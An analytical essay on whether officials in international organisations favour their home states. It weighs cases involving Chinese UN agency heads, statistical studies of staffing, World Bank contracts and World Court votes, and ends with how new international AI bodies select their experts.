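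Chinese nationals also held senior posts below agency head, including at UNIDO, the ILO and WIPO. Wang was still a deputy at WIPO. Xu Haoliang, second in command at the UN Development Programme, was its acting head from June to December 2025. The two most senior officials, Li and Qu, seem to have stayed in their posts since the memo. Li appeared at a conference as head of his department on 30 June, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Li Junhua, Under-Secretary-General for Economic and Social Affairs, UN DESA* (2026), and Qu opened a session of the FAO Council on 30 November.

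### Wu Hongbo and the removal of Dolkun Isa

The number of Chinese nationals elected to head agencies does not show whether they favoured China. The best evidence of an official favouring China comes from the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which the Chinese diplomat Wu Hongbo ran before Liu Zhenmin and Li Junhua.

On 26 April 2017 Dolkun Isa attended a UN forum on indigenous issues in New York. Isa campaigns from Germany for the Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people in China's Xinjiang region. He had full accreditation, but UN security officers confronted him in a hallway after he left the conference room and ordered him out of the building without giving a reason, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Rights Abuses Infect UN* (2017). *The Costs of International Advocacy*, also by Human Rights Watch, reports that the UN spokesperson's office later gave the organisation no substantive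 information about the incident.

Wu explained the removal on Chinese state television after leaving the UN. In Schaefer's account of the interview, Wu acknowledged that UN officials were not supposed to take instructions from governments, but said his nationality required him to act in China's interests. He said, "We have to strongly defend the motherland's interests," and gave the example of telling UN security to remove a "Xinjiang separatist" from a seminar. When an Assistant Secretary-General complained that this violated freedom of speech, Wu used his higher rank to intimidate his colleague.

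The date of the broadcast is uncertain. *Politics & Diplomacy* (2019), a news page of UNPO, an organisation for unrepresented peoples of which Isa was vice-president, gives 25 April 2019. The World Uyghur Congress, which Isa then led, wrote in European Interest's *Dolkun Isa participates in UN Indigenous Forum despite growing Chinese influence* only that the video had "surfaced" in the past month. The original broadcast could have been earlier.

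Wu cited China's national interest to justify removing Isa, although he might have had an ordinary security reason. Interpol, the international police organisation, still had a "red notice" out for Isa at the time, asking police to find him. It withdrew the notice in February 2018 after nearly two decades, according to Radio Free Asia's *Exiled Uyghur Leader Says 'Red Notice' Demonstrates China's Harassment of Critics Abroad*. But the UN had accredited Isa despite the notice. Wu may have exaggerated his part to please a patriotic audience, although the removal itself is well documented.

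None of these accounts shows that Beijing ordered the removal. The Chinese delegation had tried to keep Isa out, so Wu could have received a request. But by his own explanation he did not need one, because he already believed he knew what his country required, so the case is mainly one of shared belief. Wu still plainly breached the UN oath, which commits officials to act with only the organisation's interests in view.

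Isa's own organisation, the World Uyghur Congress, also accused Wu's successor, Liu Zhenmin, of trying to exclude Isa in 2018, when Isa could not enter for almost a week. Liu made no comparable admission. Isa took part in the forum in 2019, while Liu still headed the department.

### Zhao Houlin on Huawei and the Belt and Road

Zhao's critics accused him of using the ITU to promote Chinese companies and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme for building infrastructure abroad. Their evidence is mostly his public statements. In April 2017 he told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, "We are proud of the Belt and Road Initiative raised by China" (CGTN 2017). He also praised Huawei and ZTE, China's two main makers of telecoms equipment.

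The ITU signed an agreement with China that year to help countries strengthen their communication networks. In 2019 Zhao planned to attend Beijing's second Belt and Road forum, according to China Daily's *ITU vows to join hands with China*.

Zhao justified his support for the initiative by saying that networks need a great deal of investment and that countries would have a better chance of raising it through the initiative (Ma, 2017, *ITU official vows to boost connectivity*). The head of any telecoms agency might welcome a government that offered to pay for cables in poor countries. Lam and Fung report that the UN refugee chief and the UN children's agency UNICEF, which an American headed, also praised the initiative. They suggest that such praise shows the benefit to China of having its people inside the UN system. It seems at least as likely that agencies short of money, whoever runs them,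 praise large donors.

His remarks on Huawei are harder to defend. In April 2019 the United States was urging its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks because China might use the equipment for espionage. Zhao told reporters in Geneva that there was "no proof so far", according to Computerworld's *Huawei allegations driven by politics not evidence* (2019). He also suggested that politics and trade, rather than evidence, were behind the American concerns.

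Zhao could fairly say that nobody had brought the ITU a case against Huawei. Malaysiakini's *Huawei allegations driven by politics not evidence* reports that the ITU's expert group on security, which included an official from the US Department of Homeland Security and one from ZTE, had received no proposal on 5G. The National's *UN's ITU says no evidence Huawei 5G equipment poses security concerns* reports that Zhao also said Huawei had to follow all security standards.

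However, a government might want to avoid a supplier because of what the supplier's home state could make it do in future, even without proof of past spying. By commenting on American motives, Zhao also took a side in a dispute between two member states, which was against the 1954 code of conduct. An American agency head who called the same fears well founded would have raised the same problem.

Critics also said that Chinese proposals to redesign the internet's technical rules would build in authoritarian control. The opinion piece *Chinese Leadership Corrupts Another UN Organization* blamed Zhao because the ITU had provided a forum for the proposals. But member states are entitled to bring proposals to the ITU, and Zhao would have shown more bias by refusing to let China do so.

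Zhao seems to have combined advocacy for China with sincere belief in the projects. There is no public evidence that Beijing told him what to say, and his statements about the Belt and Road are the kind many governments hope for when they nominate a candidate.

### Fang Liu, Taiwan and the ICAO hack

Fang Liu's critics charged that ICAO excluded Taiwan and that she obstructed an inquiry into a cyberattack from China. Taiwan governs itself and is a major air traffic hub, but Beijing claims it as Chinese territory, and it has no seat at the UN. During her term ICAO rejected Taiwan's efforts to attend its meetings. In January 2020, early in the covid-19 outbreak, ICAO blocked the Twitter accounts of scholars, analysts and congressional staff who asked whether it would include Taiwan in its planning, according to Lam and Fung.

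At the WHO, by comparison, Taiwan attended the annual assembly as an observer for seven years, according to UNPO, all under Chan. The WHO excluded it in 2017, shortly before she left, and again the next year under Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, an Ethiopian. Beijing's relations with Taipei, which worsened after Tsai Ing-wen became Taiwan's president in 2016, explain this pattern better than the nationality of the agency's head.

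Fang Liu therefore probably had little freedom to invite Taiwan against Beijing's wishes. But no membership rule required ICAO to block people on Twitter for asking a question. The blocks show that the organisation was too anxious about offending China, but they don't show who ordered them.

In the November 2016 cyberattack, hackers used ICAO's servers to spread malicious software to its partners in the aviation industry. Internal documents suggested that the attacker "most likely" belonged to Emissary Panda, an espionage group with ties to the Chinese government, according to *Montreal-based UN aviation agency tried to cover up 2016 cyberattack, documents show* (Arbec, 2019), a report for the Canadian broadcaster CBC.

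According to the CBC report, quoted by SecureWorld (2019), the same documents suggest that four members of ICAO's technology team tried to hide evidence of their own incompetence. Confidential sources said that Fang Liu had rejected internal advice to investigate the four, according to Security Affairs' *Only now we known that International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) was hacked*. In a statement carried by SecurityWeek, ICAO replied that the reports contained "many erroneous interpretations" and greatly exaggerated the seriousness of the attack, and that it had since improved its security.

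The House Select Committee on the CCP calls this perhaps the most glaring abuse of power among its cases and sees signs of a coordinated Chinese effort. It notes that American prosecutors later indicted James Wan, who had led ICAO's technology team, over an alleged scheme to sell Chinese drones and missiles to Libyan fighters between 2019 and 2023. ICAO dismissed him in 2021, so part of the alleged scheme took place while he worked there.

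This evidence is too weak to support the committee's conclusion. The alleged arms deal began more than two years after the hack, and an indictment is only an accusation. If Fang Liu did refuse an inquiry, she might have wanted to protect China, but she might equally have wanted to protect her staff or her reputation as a manager. Executive heads of many nationalities have had the last two motives. An outside investigation at the time could have helped establish which explanation was right.

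### Qu Dongyu at the FAO

Qu's critics object to how he runs the FAO as well as to what he says. DW's *China. Power. Food* (2024), a summary of a German television documentary, reports that the FAO had two Chinese directors before his election and six by January 2024. One of the six was responsible for crop protection, which includes pesticides.

Internal documents seen by the documentary's researchers showed dozens of approved shipments of problematic pesticides to Asia and Africa since 2020. Many contained ingredients that the EU no longer allows because they are toxic. The critics argued that the FAO had departed from its own policy of making farmers less dependent on pesticides, VOA reported. In its reply to the researchers, the FAO denied supplying any "highly hazardous" pesticides and said that the receiving country had approved every product. It did not answer questions about particular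 approvals.

The FAO's reply has some merit, because European rules do not bind an African government facing a different pest. Some of the approvals were for emergencies such as locust plagues, but others were for weedkillers and fungicides, which a locust plague does not justify. Even so, the documents as DW describes them do not show that Qu or his director approved the shipments to help Chinese manufacturers. An investigator would need to know who made the products and whether the FAO had turned down safer ones to establish that.

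DW also reported that China pays the salaries of some Chinese officers at the FAO. Other countries do the same for their nationals, but Chinese tender documents emphasized "political ideology" and required the officers to report regularly on their work to the Chinese embassy in Rome. Of the arrangements in these cases, this one most closely resembles the Soviet system, in which UN officials reported to their mission. Officers who report to an embassy do not necessarily receive orders from it, but a government that pays officials and receives regular reports on their work can easily give them orders.

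The tender documents concern these officers, not Qu himself. *The United Nations and China's Rise*, an analysis by the German aid organisation Welthungerhilfe, reports that diplomats in Rome think it rather likely that he coordinates closely with the embassy, but adds that it is less clear how far this goes beyond "bad practices elsewhere in the UN". It also links some projects under Qu's Hand-in-Hand Initiative, in countries such as Panama and Laos, to Chinese economic and political interests. Those countries might have wanted the projects anyway.

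According to the House committee, Qu also asked the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent UN oversight body, to postpone until 2024 an evaluation of his reforms that it had already begun, and it agreed. The member states therefore voted on his second term in July 2023 without the unit's findings. The delay clearly helped Qu, but any agency head facing re-election could have wanted it, so it is weak evidence of his loyalty to China.

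Qu Dongyu ran unopposed for re-election as head of the Food and Agriculture Organization in 2023 and won 168 of 182 votes, according to the South China Morning Post, although Western governments had widely criticised him. Many states were evidently content with him or saw no point in opposing him. The vote does not establish whether he has been independent, since a government can benefit from an agency head who favours China.

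### Party discipline, the intelligence law and Meng Hongwei

Chinese officials face pressures at home that most of their Western colleagues do not. Qu joined the Communist Party in 1986, according to the House committee. New members swear to carry out the party's decisions and keep its secrets, but Article 100 bars officials from taking instructions from a political party as well as from a government.

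The two promises conflict as written, but party membership is poor evidence of a particular official's loyalty. The party has about 100 million members, and hardly anyone becomes a Chinese deputy minister without joining. A rule against party members would exclude almost every Chinese candidate with senior government experience, whether or not they had taken orders.

Critics also cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of June 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for this help. The law makes no exception for Chinese citizens who work for international organisations, so an intelligence officer could cite it when asking a Chinese UN official for confidential papers.

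Lawyers have debated the law mainly in connection with Huawei. Those who read it narrowly stress the words "in accordance with law" and Article 8, which requires intelligence agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. In a 2018 opinion written for Huawei, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun concluded that the state could not, under Chinese law, order manufacturers to plant secret access points in their equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in 2019 that legal limits do little to restrain the Chinese party-state, so a company could not rely on them to refuse a request.

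Clarke's argument is more relevant to international officials. If Chinese courts would not protect someone who refused, the wording of Article 7 makes little difference, and repealing it would not make the official much safer. The law also explains less about the cases here than its critics suggest. It concerns intelligence work and does not require an agency head to praise Chinese infrastructure. Wu had Isa removed two months before China adopted the law, and the ICAO hack happened even earlier.

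The treatment of Meng Hongwei was a more direct warning to Chinese officials abroad. The Chinese authorities detained Meng, then president of Interpol, on a visit home in autumn 2018. Schaefer writes that they accused him of abuse of power and of refusing to "follow party decisions". A Chinese court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for taking bribes.

Interpol withdrew the notice against Isa while Meng was president, but no public evidence connects that decision to Meng's arrest, and Meng may simply have been corrupt. Schaefer therefore goes further than the evidence in treating the arrest as an example of how China acts when an official fails to advance its interests. The accusation about party decisions still matters, because other Chinese officials could see that a high international post did not place them beyond party discipline.

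Meng was also not an international civil servant in the usual sense. Interpol's president holds an elected post and can keep a job at home, while a Secretary General runs the permanent staff. Meng remained a vice-minister of public security during his presidency, which is why Human Rights Watch thought Interpol's credibility was "on the line". The UN staff rules would have barred this double role, because they require officials to serve only the organisation. But the Chinese government could detain a UN official on home leave just as easily, and in 1989 it tried to recall three of its interpreters from the UN.

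### China's claim to more posts

Beijing says publicly that there is a single international system with the United Nations at its core, and that China supports it. China's share of contributions to the regular UN budget rose from about 2 per cent in 2006 to 20 per cent in 2026, close to the American share of 22 per cent, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. By the UN's calculation, China still had too few staff there at the end of 2023, according to Devex's *China ramps up push for more UN jobs*. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Devex that Chinese officials openly argue for a larger share of the top jobs if the United States fails to pay its dues.

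The claim is reasonable under the Charter's rule on geographical distribution, although the Charter ranks competence and integrity higher. It is harder to accept in light of a Chinese foreign ministry statement, quoted by the House committee, about turning financial obligations into "institutional rights" to safeguard national interests. A government that regards posts as a return on its payments will probably expect something from the people who fill them.

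China can also gain influence without asking any official to break the oath. It is the only contributor to the UN Peace and Development Trust Fund, and Chinese officials hold four of the five seats on the committee that advises on which projects to support, according to Lam and Fung. The economic department's programme office helps manage the fund, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission lists a Chinese national, Lu Haitian, as head of that office. Japan set up a similar fund, but its project advisers are of several nationalities. Beijing has an open, lawful say in how the Chinese fund's money is spent, so Lu would not need secret instructions to carry out its wishes.

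Some scholars think outsiders exaggerate what China has achieved at the UN. *Towards a UN with Chinese characteristics*, a British Academy paper, calls China's growing power there a "widely held but under-investigated assumption", although it finds that Beijing's emphasis on the state challenges liberal values the UN has long promoted. Lam and Fung point out that China does not always get its way. In 2019 it nominated a former Hong Kong police chief to run the UN drugs and crime office, but the Secretary-General chose Ghada Waly, an Egyptian. Members of the Security Council have also begun to resist mentions of the Belt and Road in resolutions.

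These setbacks show that other governments can limit China's influence, but the complaint about Wu could still be valid, because an official can misuse a post even if his government loses most of the UN elections it contests.

### What other powers expect of their nationals

Other governments also expect to gain from having their nationals in charge. Schaefer argued in 2019 that the United States should take "all reasonable steps" to have an American, or someone from a like-minded country, lead the IAEA because of the agency's work on Iran. He also wanted Washington to vet candidates to ensure their independence. Both aims can be met only if the person chosen would reach conclusions Washington likes without being told to. Wu's case shows the danger of relying on such agreement between an official and a government, although he went much further by using his rank against a colleague.

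Schaefer argues that Western officials are more likely to act against their governments' wishes because they do not expect punishment at home. This is his best argument for treating the Chinese cases differently. A French or American agency head who angers the government may lose its support for a second term, while a Chinese one also has to consider Meng's imprisonment. But fear of punishment explains only why officials might obey orders they disagree with. Officials from any country may do what their governments want because they already agree with them.

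The next election for head of the FAO is in July 2027, shortly before Qu's second term ends. Three EU members have nominated candidates: Phil Hogan of Ireland, Maurizio Martina of Italy and Luis Planas of Spain, according to *EU Heads of Missions meeting*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Italy's agriculture minister, Francesco Lollobrigida, said his government backed Martina despite their political differences because "Italy deserved to have that role" at the Rome-based organisation, Eunews (2026) reported. Lollobrigida was making a national claim to an international post, much as Beijing does, but if Martina won, he could refuse a request from Rome and still go home safely.

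## What statistics show about officials favouring their home states

Governments want their nationals in international posts, but it is less clear what they gain from this. They might gain little more than prestige. An official might also help compatriots unasked, for instance by thinking of a former colleague when a job comes up. Or an official might follow instructions from home, which Article 100 forbids. Researchers have good data on how states compete for posts and some on whether officials help compatriots. They have hardly any on whether officials follow instructions from home, because these can be given in private telephone calls, which do not appear in records of hiring, contracts and votes.

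### Staff numbers under a compatriot

Researchers have compiled the nationalities of the professional staff, heads and deputy heads of 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022. Professional staff are the specialists agencies recruit worldwide, and the count leaves out consultants and anyone employed for less than a year. The researchers wanted to know whether the number of professional staff from a country grew faster in an agency in the year after one of that country's nationals had been its head or deputy head.

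Simply comparing countries that have a national at the top of an agency with those that don't would be misleading, because rich countries win more of the top posts and also have more qualified applicants, so they would have large staffs anyway. The researchers therefore used fixed effects, which compare each country with itself in the same agency over time. For example, they compare the growth of Brazil's staff at the FAO in years with a Brazilian at the top with its growth there in other years. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as whether a country helped found the agency. A separate adjustment for each year removes changes that affected every country, such as a budget cut across the UN.

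The study also uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes rather than levels. Suppose the number of staff from a country grew by 6 per cent after one of its nationals took over as leader, while the number from countries without a national as leader grew by 2 per cent. The estimated effect would be the difference, 4 percentage points.

The actual estimate was close to that. The coefficient on leadership was 0.041, or 0.038 after the researchers controlled for each country's working-age population, economy, education, corruption and democracy. Because they measured growth in logarithms, 0.038 means that staff grew about 4 percentage points faster per year. That is sizeable compared with the average growth of 2.3 per cent, but it amounts to few people. A country with 100 professionals in an agency would gain about four extra per year, and one with ten would gain less than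 half a person.

The researchers calculated that five years of leadership would add 20 people to the original 100. The true gain is probably smaller, because in some of their estimates it shrank soon after the leader took office. They found no effect on general service staff, who do support work and whom agencies usually hire locally.

A difference-in-differences estimate is reliable only if a country's staff numbers would have followed the same trend as other countries' without a leader from that country. Staff numbers had not been rising unusually fast before the leaders arrived, which supports this assumption. The ordinary method can give wrong answers when the effect varies between countries, but two newer methods that allow for this also gave positive and statistically significant results.

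These checks would not detect a government that campaigned for the top post, increased its voluntary payments and encouraged its nationals to apply for jobs, all in the same year. The number of its nationals on staff would then rise after the election even if the new leader had done nothing to help. Candidates for these posts often promise extra money from their home governments, which UN observers call a "dowry", and governments that pay for a particular programme can often supply people to run it.

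Money appears to explain part of the gain. Countries with a national leading the agency gave more in voluntary contributions, and higher contributions were associated with more staff. Leadership still had an effect after the researchers controlled for these contributions. But once they controlled for friendly dealings between the agency and the country, as counted from news reports, the remaining effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

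Between 1996 and 2010, leaders from rich countries brought in more compatriots, but the effect weakened after that. For leaders from developing countries, a group that includes China, the effect became statistically significant only after 2010. Countries that voted like the leader's home state in the General Assembly also gained staff, even when they did not share its language. Governments may be trading favours, or leaders may know more people in friendly countries.

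The study is good evidence that states tend to gain staff at agencies led by their nationals. It is weaker evidence that these leaders favour compatriots, because the home government's money and effort may explain much of the gain. It does not show whether the new staff went on to serve their home state.

### Who has held the top posts

Another dataset covers the Secretariat and the UN's funds and programmes from 1947 to 2007. Its compilers took the names of about 80 of the most senior officials each year from the UN yearbooks and looked up their nationalities. They divided each country's share of these posts by its share of the world's population. A result above one meant the country was over-represented.

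The five most over-represented countries were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Since 1950 Sweden has averaged 0.1 per cent of the world's population and 0.8 per cent of its economic output, but 4.3 per cent of the senior posts. China has averaged only about 1 per cent of the posts, far below its share of population, partly because the People's Republic did not take China's seat at the UN until 1971.

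Population is a demanding standard for judging a country's share of posts, because the Secretariat has never been staffed in proportion to population. Differences in countries' dues, which depend mainly on the size of their economies, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in their shares of posts, while differences in population accounted for 11 per cent. But Sweden had far more posts than expected even for the size of its economy.

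Of the factors tested, a country's investment in diplomacy, measured by its number of embassies, most reliably predicted its share of senior posts. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Embassies may help a government lobby for its candidates, but a government that opens embassies probably also cares more about foreign affairs and may produce better candidates.

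These figures show that posts go disproportionately to states that are rich or put effort into diplomacy, as one would expect if states compete for them. They are poor evidence that the officials favoured their home states. The Nordic countries may have done well partly because other governments expected Nordic officials to be fair, in which case their success would reflect trust in those officials' independence. Measures of neutrality did not predict success in the same data, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but a country's neutrality in foreign policy is not the same as a reputation for honest officials.

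In the UN's early years, the United States held more than 30 per cent of the senior posts. Its share then fell until about 1980, and its old allies, mainly in Western Europe, gained most of what it lost. By 2007 Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand still held 47 per cent of the posts, although their share of the world's population had fallen from 18 to 12 per cent since the UN's founding.

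The compilers estimated how much influence Washington had lost by weighting each official by how closely his or her home state voted with the United States in the General Assembly. On this measure American influence fell a good deal, because the allies' votes had moved away from Washington's. But the calculation assumes that officials share their governments' views. Sweden's votes would not predict the actions of a Swedish under-secretary-general who disagreed with the Swedish foreign ministry.

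### Reserved posts since 2007

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* found at least 30 posts that had passed between nationals of the same state since Ban Ki-moon became Secretary-General in 2007. All were at the rank of Under-Secretary-General or Assistant Secretary-General. Americans had run the children's agency UNICEF since 1947 and the World Food Programme since 1992. French nationals had led peacekeeping since 1997. Since 2007, Americans had led the political affairs department, Britons the humanitarian office and Chinese nationals the economic department.

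According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, Ban allotted several of these posts to particular states at the start of his term, and his successor, António Guterres, continued the practice. Yet in 1992 the General Assembly had declared that, as a general rule, nobody should succeed someone from their own country in a senior post. Guterres still chose Tom Fletcher in October 2024 as the sixth Briton in a row to lead the humanitarian office, despite open protest, according to The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN*.

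Two successive nationals of the same state were enough for a post to be listed, even if they served only a few years between them, so some entries are much weaker examples of a reserved post than UNICEF. The run of Ethiopian commanders in Abyei, on the border between Sudan and South Sudan, may have more to do with Ethiopia supplying the soldiers than with any claim on the post. The Center calculates that the 23 listed posts in the Secretariat make up 15 per cent of all posts at those two ranks. But nine of the 23 runs had ended by 2024, so the share still passing between nationals of the same state was closer to 9 per cent.

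The five permanent members of the Security Council make up less than 3 per cent of the UN's membership but received more than 20 per cent of senior appointments between 1995 and 2022, according to The Global Observatory. The regional group of Western European and several other rich countries has 15 per cent of the members and received about 48 per cent of the appointments.

This is strong evidence that powerful states compete for posts and keep hold of them. A state that can count on a post can also put forward someone whose views it likes. But officials' nationalities don't show whether they favoured their home states, since all six British humanitarian chiefs could have done the job with complete independence.

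### World Bank contracts

To find out whether officials help compatriots, researchers have to look at what officials do in office. In *Divided loyalties?*, Heinzel (2021) studied more than 50,000 contracts in 1,729 World Bank projects between 2000 and 2017. Governments that borrow from the Bank buy the goods and services for each project themselves. A Bank staff member called the task team leader supervises the project and checks that the government follows the Bank's purchasing rules. Some team leaders work in their own countries and others work abroad.

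Heinzel compared the same team leaders at home and abroad so that individual leniency or strictness would not distort the result. Companies from the borrowing country won about 80 per cent of contracts overall, and their chance of winning was 19 to 21 percentage points higher when the team leader was working at home. When he also allowed for conditions specific to each country in each year, such as its government or the quality of its civil service, the difference fell to about 6 points, with a margin of error running from almost zero to nearly 12. Most of the original gap therefore probably came from the particular countries and years in which team leaders worked at home.

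A preference for local companies is not necessarily favouritism, because the Bank wants them to win more contracts. Local firms tend to employ local workers and reinvest their profits in the country. A team leader who knows the country may also be better at distinguishing sound local companies from dishonest ones.

Heinzel tried to separate loyalty to the Bank from loyalty to the home country by looking at restricted bidding, in which a government limits who may compete. He reasoned that team leaders who wanted to favour compatriots would tolerate more of it. Restricted bidding was 7 to 8 percentage points less common when team leaders worked in their home country, but there was no clear difference with the full set of controls. He concluded that staff were using their local knowledge in the Bank's interest and that fears of divided loyalty "may be overblown".

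His conclusion is plausible, but the test is less decisive than it looks. With the full controls, the margin of error runs from a fall in restricted bidding of nearly 8 points to a rise of more than 5, and a 5-point rise would be about as large as the local companies' advantage in the same model. Restricted bidding is also an odd way to help local firms, because foreign companies won more often under it. A government could instead write the specifications for an open competition to suit a local firm, and a sympathetic team leader could let this pass.

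Heinzel could establish the nationality of only about half of the Bank's team leaders from public CVs and similar sources. More contracts also went to local firms when the team leader had worked on more projects in the country, whatever the leader's nationality. This supports his explanation that knowledge matters more than loyalty, but the effect was weaker and was not statistically significant under the strictest controls.

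The study therefore shows that compatriots benefit when an official works at home, but not that the official bent any rule for them. It is some evidence against the idea that helping compatriots always harms the organisation. A survey by Eckhard and Parizek (2020), which Heinzel cites, found that UN workers considered colleagues working in their own countries less impartial towards national interests there than colleagues from abroad. The survey measured opinions rather than conduct, but such opinions matter to an organisation that depends on trust, even when they are unfair.

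Nationality is only one of the personal differences that affect an official's work. *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy* (Arias, Carnegie and Clark, 2026) reviews research showing that World Bank team leaders with field experience run more successful projects. International Monetary Fund officials differ in the conditions they attach to loans and in how much they stress climate change. A government that dislikes a foreign official's report may therefore blame the official's nationality for a judgment that came from training or experience.

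### How judges vote on their own states

Hammarskjöld compared the international official to a judge, who also has sympathies and must keep them out of decisions. Researchers can test whether judges do so at the International Court of Justice, because they can usually tell how each judge voted. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect the Court's 15 judges for renewable nine-year terms. A state that comes before the Court without a national on the bench may appoint an extra judge, called an ad hoc judge, for that case.

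Posner and de Figueiredo (2004), in *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?*, examined the 56 cases since 1946 in which the judges voted on substantive questions. Judges who came from a party, or whom it had appointed ad hoc, voted for it in 143 of 160 instances (89 per cent). Other judges voted for a party 47 or 48 per cent of the time. The ad hoc judges do not account for the difference, since the permanent judges supported their own states in 49 of 56 instances.

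The United States won 43 per cent of the 21 proceedings in which it took part, while the American judge voted for it in 81 per cent of them and against it in the other four.

Strong legal arguments by the home state cannot easily explain the gap, because the bias remained when Posner and de Figueiredo compared judges who had heard the same case. However, the parties may have settled their easier disputes, leaving the Court with cases in which the law was unclear and judges' sympathies could more easily affect their votes. In a clearer case, the judge from the losing state might well have voted with the others.

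In a case between two states, the votes of their own judges often cancel out, so the other judges matter more. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Posner and de Figueiredo reported strong evidence that judges also favoured states about as rich as their own. Their earlier draft reported only weak evidence of voting by region or military alliance.

Later work supports the main finding. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, examined cases from 2005 to 2016 and again found strong evidence that judges favoured their home states or the states that had appointed them. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, analysed non-unanimous votes up to January 2023. He used a statistical model that placed judges close together if they tended to vote alike, and compared these placements with their home states' positions in the General Assembly.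 The judges divided along much the same lines as their governments. Because he left out unanimous decisions, his results show how judges divide when they disagree, but not how often they disagree.

Posner and de Figueiredo suggested three reasons why judges might vote for their own states, and none of them requires an instruction:

- Judges may identify with their country and find it hard to see a dispute from the other side, especially after a career in its service.
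- Their government can refuse to support them for another term or to give them a good job afterwards. This matters most to judges from authoritarian states, who may have nowhere else to go.
- Governments choose candidates who already share their outlook.

It is unclear from the votes which reason matters most, but comparing judges who hoped for another term with judges about to retire would help. If the retiring judges were just as partial, fear for their careers could not be the main cause. This matters for international secretariats because longer contracts can make officials less dependent on their home states but cannot change how they see the world.

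The findings weaken Hammarskjöld's comparison, since judges do not reliably set nationality aside even under rules stricter than those for most UN staff. But they do not apply directly to a secretariat. A judge at the Court must vote openly on whether the home state is right, sometimes with the whole country watching. Most officials never face so direct a test, and their managers can give work involving the home state to someone else. A state also appoints its ad hoc judge directly, whereas international organisations hire most of their own working staff. The judges' votes are the best statistical evidence that people in international posts favour their home states, but they come from the situation where doing so is most tempting.

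### What statistics cannot show about instructions

A Chinese agency head who hires more Chinese staff, an American judge who votes for the United States and a World Bank official who approves a local contract could each be obeying an order. They could also be acting on friendship, conviction, knowledge or ambition. Ege (2020), in *What international bureaucrats really want*, describes scholars as divided over what individual officials want and what drives them as a group.

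The evidence that officials obey their home governments comes from sources other than statistics: the Soviet ambassador's letters, the American estimate in 1985 that a quarter of Soviet nationals in the Secretariat were intelligence officers, and tender documents that required some Chinese officers at the FAO to report to their embassy. These sources show that some officials took orders from their governments, or at least reported to them, but they cover few people and mostly come from rival governments or journalists. Statistics cover thousands of people and are less likely to reflect one government's dispute with another, but they don't show whether officials were following orders.

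Sudden changes could help a researcher tell whether officials are following their home government's instructions or simply sympathise with it. If a government reversed its position overnight and its nationals in a secretariat reversed theirs the same week, sympathy would be a poor explanation, because people seldom change their convictions so quickly. Even then, some officials might have received no instructions and only read about the new policy in the newspaper and guessed what their government expected.

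### Johns's servant of two masters

In *A Servant of Two Masters*, Johns (2007) used a mathematical model to work out when governments would prefer a biased official, whereas studies of bias usually treat it as a defect.

The model has an official and two policymakers, who can stand for two governments. Only the official knows how each policy would turn out. An inspector, for example, might know whether a country still has banned weapons, and therefore whether sanctions would achieve anything. The official sends a message about this that both policymakers can see. The two policymakers then bargain over what to do.

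These are called cheap talk models, because the official can send any message without penalty and the listeners cannot check it. An official who cares about the outcome may slant the message to get the policy he or she prefers. The policymakers know this, so they believe the message only as far as the official has no reason to mislead them. In the model, honesty therefore depends on what the official wants and how the bargaining will go, and an oath would make no difference.

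Johns found that the best choice of official depends on each policymaker's bargaining power. If both must accept whatever they agree on, they do best with a moderate official, but if at least one can walk away and act alone, a biased official can be better.

The second result is surprising, but the logic of cheap talk suggests a reason for it. A powerful state may suspect a weaker one of hiding weapons and be able to invade without anyone's agreement. An inspector who wants above all to prevent a war then has a reason to report that there are no weapons, whatever the inspection found, so the powerful state would learn little from that report. It would have much more reason to believe the same report from an inspector known to share its suspicions, because that inspector would be speaking against his or her own leanings.

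Johns illustrated the model with the UN inspections in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, where the United States could act outside the Security Council. That the United States invaded despite the findings of Blix's inspectors is consistent with the idea that a moderate's report has little influence on a state that has an alternative. It does not prove the idea, since the American government might have ignored an American inspector just as readily.

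The model also leaves out much of what makes bias dangerous in a real organisation. Its official only sends a message to both sides at once, whereas a real inspector can pass one government a plan of the other's factory. To choose the right official, the policymakers would also need a good idea of where each candidate's sympathies lie, and rival governments would have to agree about that, which they rarely do. An official whom Washington considers sceptical but fair may look to Beijing like an American agent.

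## How international AI bodies choose their experts and staff, 2023–2026

The international AI bodies that governments have set up since 2023 have mostly avoided the problem of divided loyalty that inspectors face, because few of their people see anything secret. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report both use outside experts to assess existing research. Some people in a network of national AI safety institutes test unreleased models, but they work for their own countries' institutes. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026, will have its own secretariat, but by August its members had not decided who would lead it.

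| Body | Who chooses the people | Who pays | Length of service | Personal capacity | Confidential material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Existing UN budget and voluntary gifts | Three years | Yes | No right of access |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair picks writers; governments nominate advisers | Britain provides most of the secretariat | No fixed term | Writers are independent; many advisers are officials | Not needed for its reviews of research |
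| Network of institutes | Each institute | Each member government | Set by each institute | No | Some institutes test unreleased models |
| WAICO | Unsettled in August 2026 | Member states' dues, gifts and project income | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### The UN scientific panel

The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it.

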